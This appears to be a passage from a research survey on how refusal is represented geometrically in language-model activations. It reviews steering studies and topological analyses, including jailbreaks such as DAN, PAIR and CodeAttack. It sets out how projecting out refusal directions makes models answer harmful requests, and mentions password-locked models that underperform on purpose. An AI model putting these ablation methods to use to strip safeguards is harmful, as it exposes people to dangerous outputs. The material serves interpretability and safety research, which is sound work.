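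In the injected samples, components merged at larger distances on average, there were usually fewer loops, and the remaining loops persisted over a wider range of distances. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", meaning that a few large features replaced many small ones, although the points were more spread out. In Llama 3 70B, however, the number of loops showed no consistent trend across layers, and in two other models the difference in one loop measure reversed in a late layer.

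They also studied models trained to underperform until a prompt contains a password. They report the same pattern in these models, but tested this kind of attack on only two, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

A simple classifier that used only the barcodes separated clean samples from injected ones without error. But each item it classified was a summary of 4,096 prompts, so this doesn't mean it could recognize a single attack. An injected task may also make prompts more varied, which could spread out their activations even if the model processed the prompts normally.

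These barcodes describe the shape of a sample, not of a decision region. Each finite component bar ends at the length of one link in the shortest network joining all the points, so the average death is the average link length. Doubling every activation's distance from the origin would double this average, but the number of pieces in the refusal region could stay the same. In the circle example, the sample has a loop even if the model refuses throughout the disc inside the circle. The barcodes also would not show a small sealed pocket, because Fay and colleagues computed only components and loops.

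In a simpler measurement, they grouped injected prompts by whether the model followed the hidden instruction, ignored it or refused it. For each activation, they compared the variance of its nearest neighbours along their main direction with the variance in all other directions. In the middle layers, neighbourhoods of followed and ignored injections spread in more directions than those of clean prompts, while refused injections lay in a more compressed area. This suggests that refused prompts resemble one another more closely, but it doesn't establish the size or shape of the refusal region.

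### Harmful but not refused

The maps above mostly group prompts by harmfulness or by attack, both of which differ from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that activations for accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones cluster by harmfulness at the end of the instruction but, at the end of the whole prompt, by whether the model refused.

Zhao and colleagues grouped each activation by whether it was more similar to the cluster of refused harmful prompts or the cluster of accepted harmless prompts. This method assigns every activation to one of the two clusters, so it would not reveal a third cluster far from both. They also checked neighbouring tokens, but only activations at the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of misjudged prompt by harmfulness in all the models. Refusal seems to form later, since models refuse harmful requests much less often without the template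 tokens after the instruction.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction that are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Their jailbreak prompts generally scored low on refusal, but some scored high on harmfulness. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness clusters caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness reading, so the compliance region can apparently grow a good deal while the harmful-content region stays much the same.

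Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters at the end of the prompt might still reflect harmfulness, because the model might accept some harmful requests after misjudging them as harmless by that point. But in their steering tests, the refusal direction mostly left the model's judgement of harm unchanged, which counts against this explanation.

Other studies found the same separation. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, one jailbreak cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%. The harmful prompts that the model then answered had an average harmfulness score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for harmful prompts it refused and 0.055 for benign prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a reply at once instead of writing it from left to right. A classifier applied to the states at the reply's positions gave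 a median score of 0.998 when a model complied with a harmful request and 0.008 when it refused a benign one. But a tenth of the benign refusals scored above 0.917, so the classifier may also have been partly detecting refusal.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tried to isolate the two directions by running three models with and without the attention heads most involved in refusal. With those heads off, the difference between harmful and benign activations should reflect harmfulness alone. Subtracting it from the same difference with the heads on should leave refusal:

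$$v_H \approx h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmful}} - h^{\text{off}}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_R \approx \big(h^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmful}} - h^{\text{on}}_{\text{benign}}\big) - v_H$$

In practice, they fitted linear classifiers to these differences. The cosine similarity between the directions was about $-0.9$ in early layers and moved towards that of random vector pairs in deep layers. Wu and colleagues interpret the early value as a sign of a reflex that ties recognizing harm to refusing. But $v_H$ has a minus sign in the formula for $v_R$, which could by itself make the cosine negative. Chua and colleagues, who computed each direction from a separate average, found a positive similarity in the middle layers. In both studies, the directions were closest to independent in late layers.

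Wu and colleagues also pushed activations along the harmfulness direction while the models answered 100 ambiguous but innocent prompts. Mistral interpreted 74% of them as harmful and Qwen 96%, and both models refused more than 93% of those. Llama interpreted 42% as harmful, but refused fewer than a tenth of those and usually wrote something harmful with a warning attached. When the refusal heads were turned off, even a very strong push produced no refusals. The link between the two regions therefore differs from model to model and depends on a particular set of heads.

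Chua and colleagues used both directions to map three jailbreak methods, known as DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack. They computed the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the last instruction token for harmfulness and after the template for refusal. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the successful jailbreaks fell in three separate places:

| Prompts | Along the harmfulness direction | Along the refusal direction | Model's reply |
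|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | high | high | refusal |
| DAN | high | low | answer |
| PAIR | low | high | answer |
| CodeAttack | low | low | answer |
| Benign requests | low | low | answer |

Surprisingly, PAIR prompts score high along this refusal direction and still get answers, so they don't fit a half-space along it. A half-space along some other direction remains possible, because Chua and colleagues computed this one from the averages of two groups of prompts and did not fit it to the border between refusing and answering.

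The positions change once the model starts to reply. Chua and colleagues measured each type of prompt at the token of the reply where its signal peaked. At these tokens, activations for DAN and PAIR clustered with those for ordinary harmful text, while those for CodeAttack stayed separate, with weaker signals along both directions. So a model's activations can enter the harmful-content region partway through a reply, even if the prompt did not put them there.

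Chua and colleagues then trained the model to activate both directions on harmful prompts. After training, the DAN and PAIR clusters lay near the plain harmful requests, but CodeAttack stayed near the benign ones. PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, while CodeAttack's fell only from 35% to 29%. These results are consistent with the clusters' positions, but they do not prove that moving the clusters caused the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful and harmless prompts cut PAIR's success rate to 5%, although that model refused many more harmless requests.

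These experiments make it very likely that an activation can lie inside the harmful-content region but outside the refusal region. This removes one reason to expect pockets. A jailbroken activation deep in the harmful region would need a gap in the refusal region around it if harmfulness and refusal were the same thing, but not if the two regions have separate borders. Suppose both borders are flat and cross at an angle. They divide activation space into four wedges, and the wedge of harmful requests that the model answers shares a border with the wedge of harmless requests that it answers. A jailbroken activation could then reach benign ones by becoming steadily less harmful, without entering the refusal region.

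Something similar could be true of the jailbreak map. If the model refused exactly when both projections were high, the answered part of the plane would be a single connected L-shaped region containing the DAN, PAIR, CodeAttack and benign clusters. This is only an illustration, because the real border may depend on thousands of other dimensions.

### From clusters to components

Harmful prompts often form several clusters. Hildebrandt and colleagues saw them split into sub-clusters at layer 11 of Qwen2-1.5B. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the directions for different kinds of harm share a structured space without converging on one direction. These results may suggest that the harmful-content region is in several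 pieces, but they don't establish it.

Separate clusters of harmful prompts don't show that the harmful region is disconnected, because clusters also depend on which prompts the researchers chose. A dataset with no requests that combine two topics will probably leave a gap between their clusters, even though the model might represent every activation in that gap as harmful.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a single cluster can include points from two components. A thin layer of activations that produce compliance could divide a refusal region in two without containing any of the sampled points. In high dimensions, the gaps between sampled points can be large enough to miss such a layer. Among 4,096 random points that vary independently in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, a typical pair is about 45 apart, and even a point's nearest neighbour is about 42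 away. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so their nearest neighbours are closer relative to the typical distance, but a sample can still look dense in a plot when its points are far apart.

The plotting method also affects whether groups look separate. A flat projection such as PCA never increases the distance between two points, so a gap in a PCA plot is a real gap in the sample. But it can hide gaps by placing separate groups on top of each other, and some separate shapes, such as two linked rings, overlap in every flat projection. t-SNE and UMAP can also hide gaps, and they can split one continuous cloud into several clusters. The sub-clusters in Qwen2-1.5B come from these two methods, so they may not be separate in the full activation space.

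Persistent homology could check whether the sub-clusters are truly separate. If they are, the barcode of the original activations should contain a few component bars much longer than the rest. That would confirm gaps in the sample, and researchers could then run the model from activations inside those gaps. If the model refused at every point along a path from one cluster to another, the two clusters would belong to the same component of the refusal region, however far apart they looked on the map.

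## Steering experiments along one or several refusal directions

In a steering experiment, researchers change a model's activations during a run, let the model continue from the changed activations and check whether it refuses. Most of this work is about how models represent refusal and how to switch it on or off. It is also relevant to whether refusal and harmful-content regions are connected, because each steered run tests a point in activation space that ordinary prompts might never reach.

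### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer and each token after the instruction, they averaged the two groups and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This difference-in-means vector points from the centre of the harmless group to the centre of the harmful one. There is one such vector for every combination of layer and token, so they used separate prompts to pick the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else. They then steered in two ways, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one:

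$$h' = h + r \ \ \text{(addition)}, \qquad h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r \ \ \text{(projection)}$$

Adding $r$ shifts every activation by the same vector, while projecting it out shifts each activation just far enough to make its coordinate along $\hat r$ zero. Arditi and colleagues added $r$ at a single layer but projected it out at every layer, in both cases at all token positions.

The experiments covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without steering, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions and few of 100 harmless ones. Projecting the refusal direction out of their activations made them answer many of the harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to describe the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous.

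In some models, the effect of projecting out the refusal direction depended on the system prompt. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests in another test set without a system prompt, and to 22.6% with the developer's default system prompt. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without it and 79.2% with it).

### Where to put zero

Projection sets the coordinate along $\hat r$ to zero, but there is no particular reason why zero should mean "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, corrected for this by measuring from the harmless average instead:

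$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r + (\hat r \cdot \mu_{\text{harmless}})\,\hat r + \alpha r$$

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the third term. At $\alpha = 0$ every activation has the coordinate of an average harmless prompt, and at $\alpha = 1$ that of an average harmful one. Marshall and colleagues applied this method to ten models. One of them, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under plain projection but coherent answers under the corrected version.

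The method also tests whether the border is flat and perpendicular to $r$. If the model refused exactly when $\hat r \cdot h$ passed some threshold, prompts given the same value of $\hat r \cdot h$ should all have the same outcome. In Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless prompts behaved almost alike at $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, but less so at 0 and 1. The outcome near the border therefore also depends on other coordinates. The border could be flat but not perpendicular to $r$, or it could be curved.

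### What one direction leaves open

If the refusal region were a half-space, that would explain why one vector can switch refusal both on and off, but some disconnected regions would explain it too. For example, harmless prompts could lie at $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$ in a plane, and harmful ones at $(2,3)$ and $(2,-3)$. If the model refuses only within a distance of 1 from either harmful prompt, the refusal region is two separate discs. Adding $(2,0)$ to either harmless prompt still switches refusal on, and subtracting it from either harmful prompt switches refusal off.

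The difference in means is $(2,0)$. Adding it to either harmless prompt gives a refusal, and projecting it out of either harmful prompt gives an answer. Yet the model would answer at the point $(2,0)$, halfway between the two harmful prompts. Steering doesn't reveal this gap because it moves activations between harmful and harmless prompts. An experimenter would have to move between the two harmful prompts to detect it.

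The difference in means need not be perpendicular to the border either, because the line joining the centres of two long, slanted clouds of points can cross the border between them at an angle. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the difference in means with a direction fitted to tell individual refusals from wrong answers. The difference in means had 96% of its length in the plane where the activations varied most, compared with 47% for the fitted direction.

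Steering along other directions can also change refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that steering towards a compliant persona suppresses refusal, although the persona direction is close to perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines of $-0.18$ in Llama and $-0.28$ in Qwen. It concludes that the persona vector doesn't simply cancel the refusal vector. This is weaker evidence against a half-space, because a push can cross a flat border at a slant. If the refusal direction is perpendicular to the border, a push with a cosine of $-0.18$ would have to be about 5.6 times as long as one straight along the refusal direction. If it isn't perpendicular, the push could be shorter.

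Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotated activations within a plane containing the refusal direction instead of moving them along a line. Rotation keeps an activation's length fixed. In an example from Qwen2.5-7B, the model refused a harmful request at 20 degrees, gave a hedged, fictional reply at 100 and complied at 200. At 300 it called the request unethical and offered a safe alternative. A flat border between refusals and answers would divide the circle of rotation into at most two arcs, one for each. The four replies fit that pattern whether the last one counts as a refusal or as an answer, but they are a very small sample.

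### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They required a direction to have two properties:

- **Monotonic scaling:** the more of the direction they add, the more likely the model is to refuse.
- **Surgical ablation:** projecting the direction out makes the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, and leaves its behaviour on harmless prompts alone.

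The training loss had one term for inducing refusal by adding the direction, another for suppressing refusal by projecting the direction out, and a third that penalized changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts. The resulting directions had fewer side effects than the difference in means. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, projecting them out lowered scores about 40% less on average than projecting out the difference in means.

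They then searched for whole cones of such directions. A cone of dimension $N$ consists of all non-negative combinations of $N$ perpendicular unit vectors, excluding zero:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the corner of a room extended forever. At each training step, Wollschläger and colleagues drew random directions from the cone, computed the loss for these directions and for the edge vectors $b_i$, then adjusted the edge vectors and made them perpendicular again.

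To test a finished cone of refusal directions, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and projected out each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest sampled directions became much less effective as the dimension grew, and in the Qwen family this happened faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four. A sample of 256 can miss rare failures. If 1% of a cone's directions didn't work, the sample would contain none of them about 8% of the time.

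A half-space can have a cone of refusal directions, so the existence of these cones doesn't show that refusal is more complicated than a half-space, though people often cite them as evidence that it is. Suppose the model refuses when $w \cdot h \ge b$, where $w = (b_1 + \dots + b_5)/\sqrt{5}$ and the $b_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Each $b_i$ has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $w$. Adding any unit vector from their five-dimensional cone to $h$ raises $w \cdot h$ by at least that much, so a long enough push in any of these directions causes a refusal, even though the border is flat. A flat border has larger cones of refusal directions too.

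Projection is a harder test because, if a harmful activation points along $w$, projecting out $w$ removes all of $w \cdot h$, but projecting out one edge vector removes only a fifth. In a cone of dimension $N$ arranged like this, projecting out an edge vector removes $1/N$. With a flat border, the edges should therefore fail first, and larger cones should be weaker at their edges. Wollschläger and colleagues report both patterns, so their results are compatible with a flat border, although they projected at every layer, which this calculation doesn't describe exactly.

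*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a more general reason why different vectors can act alike. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$ to an activation changes the model's token scores by roughly $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. In practice, many directions have almost no effect, even if none has exactly zero effect.

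Their experiments covered five traits, such as politeness, but not refusal. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to a steering vector barely changed the results. This test is fairly easy to pass if the steering vector is much longer than that. Two sentiment vectors also had similar effects, although they pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of $-0.54$). This could mean that both worked equally well or that neither did much.

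### Independent directions

Two perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter condition. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are *representationally independent* if removing either leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer:

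$$\cos(h^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(h^{(l)}_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda), \qquad \cos(h^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(h^{(l)}_{\text{without } \lambda}, \mu)$$

Training with a penalty for violating this condition produced several directions that were roughly independent of one another and of the difference-in-means direction. Each suppressed refusal much better than a random vector did, though the later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

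Wollschläger and colleagues optimized additions to harmful prompts to weaken one independent refusal direction. The additions weakened it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so the direction probably matters in parts of activation space that prompts can reach.

They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. That seems plausible, but the contributions of several mechanisms can be added together and compared with a single threshold. If a model refuses when $\lambda \cdot h + \mu \cdot h \ge b$, removing $\lambda$ lowers the total and leaves $\mu \cdot h$ unchanged, and removing both lowers it further. The refusal region is still a half-space, which is a single connected piece. Independent directions are therefore evidence about how the model computes refusal, but only indirect evidence about how many pieces the region has.

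Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that produce different kinds of refusal. They also say they cannot rule out undiscovered regions that mediate refusal.

### From a cone of directions to a region of points

A cone is a set of directions, while the refusal region is a set of points. To relate them, let $h$ be an activation at which the model answers, and consider the points $h + \alpha r$, where $r$ is any unit vector in the cone. Assume that monotonic scaling holds exactly for every $r$, and that at some distance $A$ from $h$, the model refuses coherently in every direction in the cone.

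Any two refused points within that distance can be joined by a path that runs outwards from the first point to distance $A$, crosses the cone at that distance, and comes back in to the second point. The probability of refusal never falls on the way out, and it stays above one half during the crossing. The last part of the path is the outward path from the second point in reverse, so its points are refused too. The refused points reached from $h$ therefore form one connected patch.

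The experiments tested only a sample of directions and strengths, so they support connectedness less firmly than the proof suggests. Success rates averaged over many prompts also don't show that every shift works for any particular prompt. Still, if every tested shift from one activation leads to a refusal, it is reasonable to think that the shifted points belong to the same connected region.

These experiments don't show whether one patch connects to another. Starting from a different activation gives another copy of the same cone, and the two copies are usually parallel and separate, like sheets of paper on different shelves. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two copies of a five-dimensional cone can meet only if the difference between their starting points lies in the same five dimensions. The refusal region may well fill the space between them, but it may also consist of separate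 pieces, as with the two discs.

One could test whether refusal regions are connected by steering two unrelated harmless prompts, say about yoga and tax returns, until the model refuses both, and then running the model from points on the straight line between the two steered activations. If it refused at all of them, the regions would almost certainly be connected. If it didn't, a curved path might still connect them.

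A similar test could check for pockets. At $\alpha = -0.5$, the method of Marshall and colleagues makes Llama 3 8B answer most prompts, both harmful and harmless. The steered activations all have the same coordinate along $\hat r$, and so do the points between them. If the model gave coherent answers at every point from a steered harmful activation to a steered harmless one, and from there to the same harmless activation before steering, the steered harmful activation would not be in a pocket.

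### How many dimensions refusal needs

Published estimates of refusal's dimension seem to conflict, partly because researchers have asked different questions. Wollschläger and colleagues asked how many perpendicular directions *can* control refusal. Others have asked how many are *needed* to control it, or whether different kinds of refusal have different directions.

The directions that Joad and colleagues computed for eleven kinds of refusal are only moderately similar, but adding any of them had much the same effect. As they increased the strength, models refused more harmful prompts and more benign ones at about the same rate. At the strengths they report for Gemma-2-9B, each direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both kinds of prompt. Similar rates this high aren't very informative, since almost any sufficiently strong push towards refusal would produce them. The direction for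 incomplete requests was weaker in the other models and produced refusals for only about half of the prompts in Qwen-7B.

Removing the directions gave a very different picture. The table shows how many previously refused harmful prompts stopped getting refusals:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the eleven categories | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
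| One direction from all categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is still a single vector, so removing one dimension was enough to suppress most refusals of all these kinds. It may work better than a single category's direction because averaging preserves what the directions share. Suppose each category's direction has a shared part and an equally long part of its own, as in the earlier example of jailbreak vectors. Removing one category's direction then removes half of an activation's coordinate along the shared part. Averaging all eleven directions largely cancels the separate parts, so removing the average direction removes eleven twelfths of that coordinate.

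Joad and colleagues found something like this shared part with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. A small set of features was active in most kinds of refusal, and many others appeared in only one or two. The category directions also changed the wording of refusals; for example, the direction for requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a more selective effect in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the features aligned with one category's direction reduced refusals mainly in that category.

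Steering along different directions can also produce similar replies from different activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, two directions turned wrong answers into refusals equally well. One moved the activations towards those of ordinary refusals, while the other produced unusual activations dominated by features for a refusal's opening words. So the refusal region includes more than the activations of ordinary refusals, but this doesn't show whether the two sets of activations are connected.

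The cosine similarity between two directions can be low because of the layer chosen for the comparison. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal direction for Belarusian was closely aligned with the English one, while the direction for Bashkir was almost perpendicular to it. But the comparison used layer 30, and the Bashkir signal peaked around layers 35 to 40.

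In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues asked how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions at which addition reliably induces refusal, projection reliably suppresses it, and further dimensions add little. Only coherent replies count as successes. They tested one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

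One dimension was enough to stop refusals of harmful requests in both models. Several different directions worked about equally well, which fits the finding that refusal directions form cones. Wang and colleagues also studied "general" refusal, in which the model is instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Even after projection with five dimensions, Llama kept refusing and Qwen's replies became incoherent.

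This result may depend on how the five dimensions were found, and a better-chosen five might work. The ones tested came from the last token of finished replies, some refusing and some agreeing, whereas the direction for harmful requests came from the prompts. A finished refusal may not contain the signal that leads a model to refuse. The instruction to refuse also stayed in the prompt, so the model could have kept following it through other positions or layers.

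We can't infer the number of pieces in a refusal region from the number of dimensions needed to control refusal. In the example with two discs, one direction gives perfect control even though the region has two pieces. A connected region can also require two dimensions. Suppose a model refuses whenever $x > 1$ or $y > 1$, with harmful prompts at $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ and harmless ones near $(0,0)$. Projecting out a direction at angle $\theta$ leaves the first prompt with $x = 3\sin^2\theta$ and the second with $y = 3\cos^2\theta$. These add up to 3, so at least one stays above 1 and the model still refuses that prompt.

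Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, made a more careful comparison of two reasons for refusing, using 213 sets of four prompts with matching topics and wording. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model couldn't know, another asked for something unsafe, and two were answerable versions of these. In six models, the cosine similarity between the directions for the two kinds of refusal peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. These values are higher than most of those between Joad and colleagues' categories, perhaps because the matched prompts removed differences in topic and style.

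A classifier trained to tell unsafe prompts from their safe versions also classified about 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts was right about only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues take this asymmetry to mean that safety refusals depend more on the shared mechanism. Alternatively, the two classifiers' boundaries may be nearly parallel but in different places, so that a classifier trained on one set of prompts has the right direction but the wrong threshold for the other.

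The parts specific to each kind of refusal became visible only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues suggest that the decision to refuse forms before the reason for it. If so, both kinds of refusal could share one region in the middle layers, though high cosine similarity between their directions alone can't establish this. Adding either direction to the activations for answerable prompts generally increased refusals, most of all in a version of Llama that the researchers had trained to give both kinds of refusal.

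Several closely related directions can also work better than one. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) found this using self-organizing maps, which fit a grid of points to the activations of harmful prompts.

These studies make it likely that refusals of harmful requests share a large component that a single direction can control. Cones and category-specific directions are compatible with this. It is less clear whether the same component covers refusals for other reasons, because Joad and colleagues' mixed direction suppressed most of them but Wang and colleagues' subspaces failed on instructed refusals.

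### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, so it can settle on refusing long after it has read the prompt. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how this affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They steered away from refusal along a difference-in-means vector and varied what happened to the chain of thought:

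| Activations steered | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew during steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

Steering along the same direction worked far better when the model could also rewrite its reasoning. With the original reasoning in place, later layers still had access to the written argument for refusing. The reasoning from a steered run was enough to make the model answer almost half of the requests without steering. This result comes from only one model, but it shows that the refusal region at one position can depend heavily on the text at other positions.

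Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models on 1,946 prompts. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain. Replies that shared a chain varied much less than replies that shared only a prompt. For some prompts, a model always refused after one chain and always complied after another.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied with such prompts. In one case, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually. Projecting out a refusal direction made all four models comply with harmful requests more often, but the method worked less reliably than in models without reasoning, and it typically cut scores on ordinary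 reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

For these prompts, the activation at the end of the prompt determines only the probability that the model will refuse, which the chain of thought then pushes towards zero or one. Tracing a path through the refusal region at that position would therefore require sampling many chains of thought at every point to check that the model refuses at least half the time. Alternatively, one could fix the chain of thought and trace the path just before the reply, but the result would apply only to that chain of thought.

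## Random shifts and small targeted changes to refused activations

In most steering experiments, researchers push activations in a direction they expect to affect refusal. Pushes in random directions show how close a refused activation is to the edge of the refusal region on all sides. Other researchers look for the smallest changes that switch a model between refusing and answering. Both methods can locate parts of the border between the refusal and answering regions, but neither shows how many separate pieces each region has.

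### The claim of a closed boundary

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal occupies an enclosed region and that jailbreaks work by moving activations out of it. They recorded last-token activations for 32,507 prompts in Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer open chat model from 2023. Of these, 20,000 were benign, 8,556 were harmful, and 3,951 were jailbreaks made with seven methods.

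The plots changed with sample size. With 100 prompts of each type, as in an earlier study, a straight line separated harmful from benign prompts in a PCA plot, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts, a straight line no longer separated the two groups, and about half of the jailbreaks lay with the harmful prompts. A t-SNE plot of layer 14 placed jailbreaks between the other two groups when each group had 60 prompts, but on the harmful side when each had 500.

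This is a good reason to distrust maps of a few dozen prompts, but it doesn't show that the full activation space lacks a flat boundary. A PCA plot can leave out a direction that separates the groups perfectly if activations vary little along it. Small samples can also make groups look separable when they aren't, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 200 points, whatever their labels. With all 28,556 harmful and benign prompts, random labels would almost never be separable, so a linear classifier that made no errors on the real labels would be strong evidence of a flat boundary.

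Gao and colleagues then shifted the activations of harmful prompts by a distance $r$ in a random direction $\hat u$:

$$a' = a + r\,\hat u$$

Vicuna refused more than 99% of the prompts at $r = 0$, and fewer as $r$ grew. The refusal rate fell steeply within a narrow range of distances, such as 10 to 20 in the first layer. Gao and colleagues used the distance where the rate fell most steeply to estimate where the "safety boundary" lies. This distance was larger in deeper layers, so they concluded that the boundary expands with depth.

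### How far a random shift has to go

Vicuna-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random shift moves an activation along any given direction by only a small fraction of the shift's length. Let $\hat u$ be a random vector of length one. The squares of its 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. All directions are equally likely, so the component of $\hat u$ along any fixed direction is also typically about $1/64$ in size. A random shift of length $r$ therefore moves an activation only about $r/64$ along that direction, forwards or backwards with equal probability.

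Suppose the refusal region has a flat boundary and a refused activation lies at distance $m$ from it. A shift aimed straight at the boundary reaches it at length $m$, but a random shift usually needs a length of about $64m$ or more. The probability that a random shift of length $r$ crosses the boundary is $1 - \Phi(64m/r)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability never exceeds one half, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

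A closed boundary gives a very different result. Suppose the model refuses inside a sphere of radius $R$, and the activation lies $m$ below the surface. A random shift is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre, so it moves the activation to a distance of about $\sqrt{(R-m)^2 + r^2}$ from the centre. Once $r$ passes roughly $\sqrt{2Rm}$, almost every shift leaves the sphere. The table compares a flat boundary with a sphere of radius $200m$:

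| Length of random shift | Shifts that cross the flat boundary | Shifts that leave the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| $16m$ | 0.003% | 8% |
| $20m$ | 0.07% | 50% |
| $32m$ | 2% | over 99% |
| $64m$ | 16% | almost 100% |
| $128m$ | 31% | almost 100% |
| Extremely long | 50% | almost 100% |

The steep falls in Vicuna's refusal rate look more like the sphere, provided that the model really does answer after the shift.

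Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor of $\sqrt d$ holds, up to a constant, for flat boundaries in $d$ dimensions, and extended the result to slightly curved ones. The curvature must be very small because a random shift moves far along the boundary before crossing it. In 4,096 dimensions, their proof for random shifts requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 20,000 times its distance from the point. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Their predictions were accurate for several image networks, whose boundaries are mostly close to flat near real images. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling for other kinds of random noise.

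An attacker who can search a random subspace for the best direction needs a much smaller shift than one who uses a single random direction. Fawzi and colleagues showed that the smallest shift that crosses the boundary within a random $k$-dimensional subspace is only about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the shortest distance to the boundary in the full $d$-dimensional space. With 41 of 4,096 dimensions, this factor is about 10.

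If researchers knew the shortest distance $m$ to the border and found that random shifts regularly crossed it well before $64m$, this would be evidence against a single flat border, but it would not establish a closed one. The border could have many flat faces. With 100 faces at distance $m$ in perpendicular directions, about 90% of random shifts of length $32m$ would cross at least one. There could also be many pockets of compliance nearby, or the search for $m$ could have missed a shorter route. Gao and colleagues did not measure $m$, so their distances can't be compared with $64m$.

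### Lost refusals and broken text

The biggest weakness in the Vicuna evidence is how Gao and colleagues counted refusals. They searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and treated any reply without one as a successful attack. A model that produces gibberish after a large shift probably won't use any of these phrases. A large enough shift in almost any direction tends to break a model, so this method could produce a closed boundary even if the border between refusing and answering were flat.

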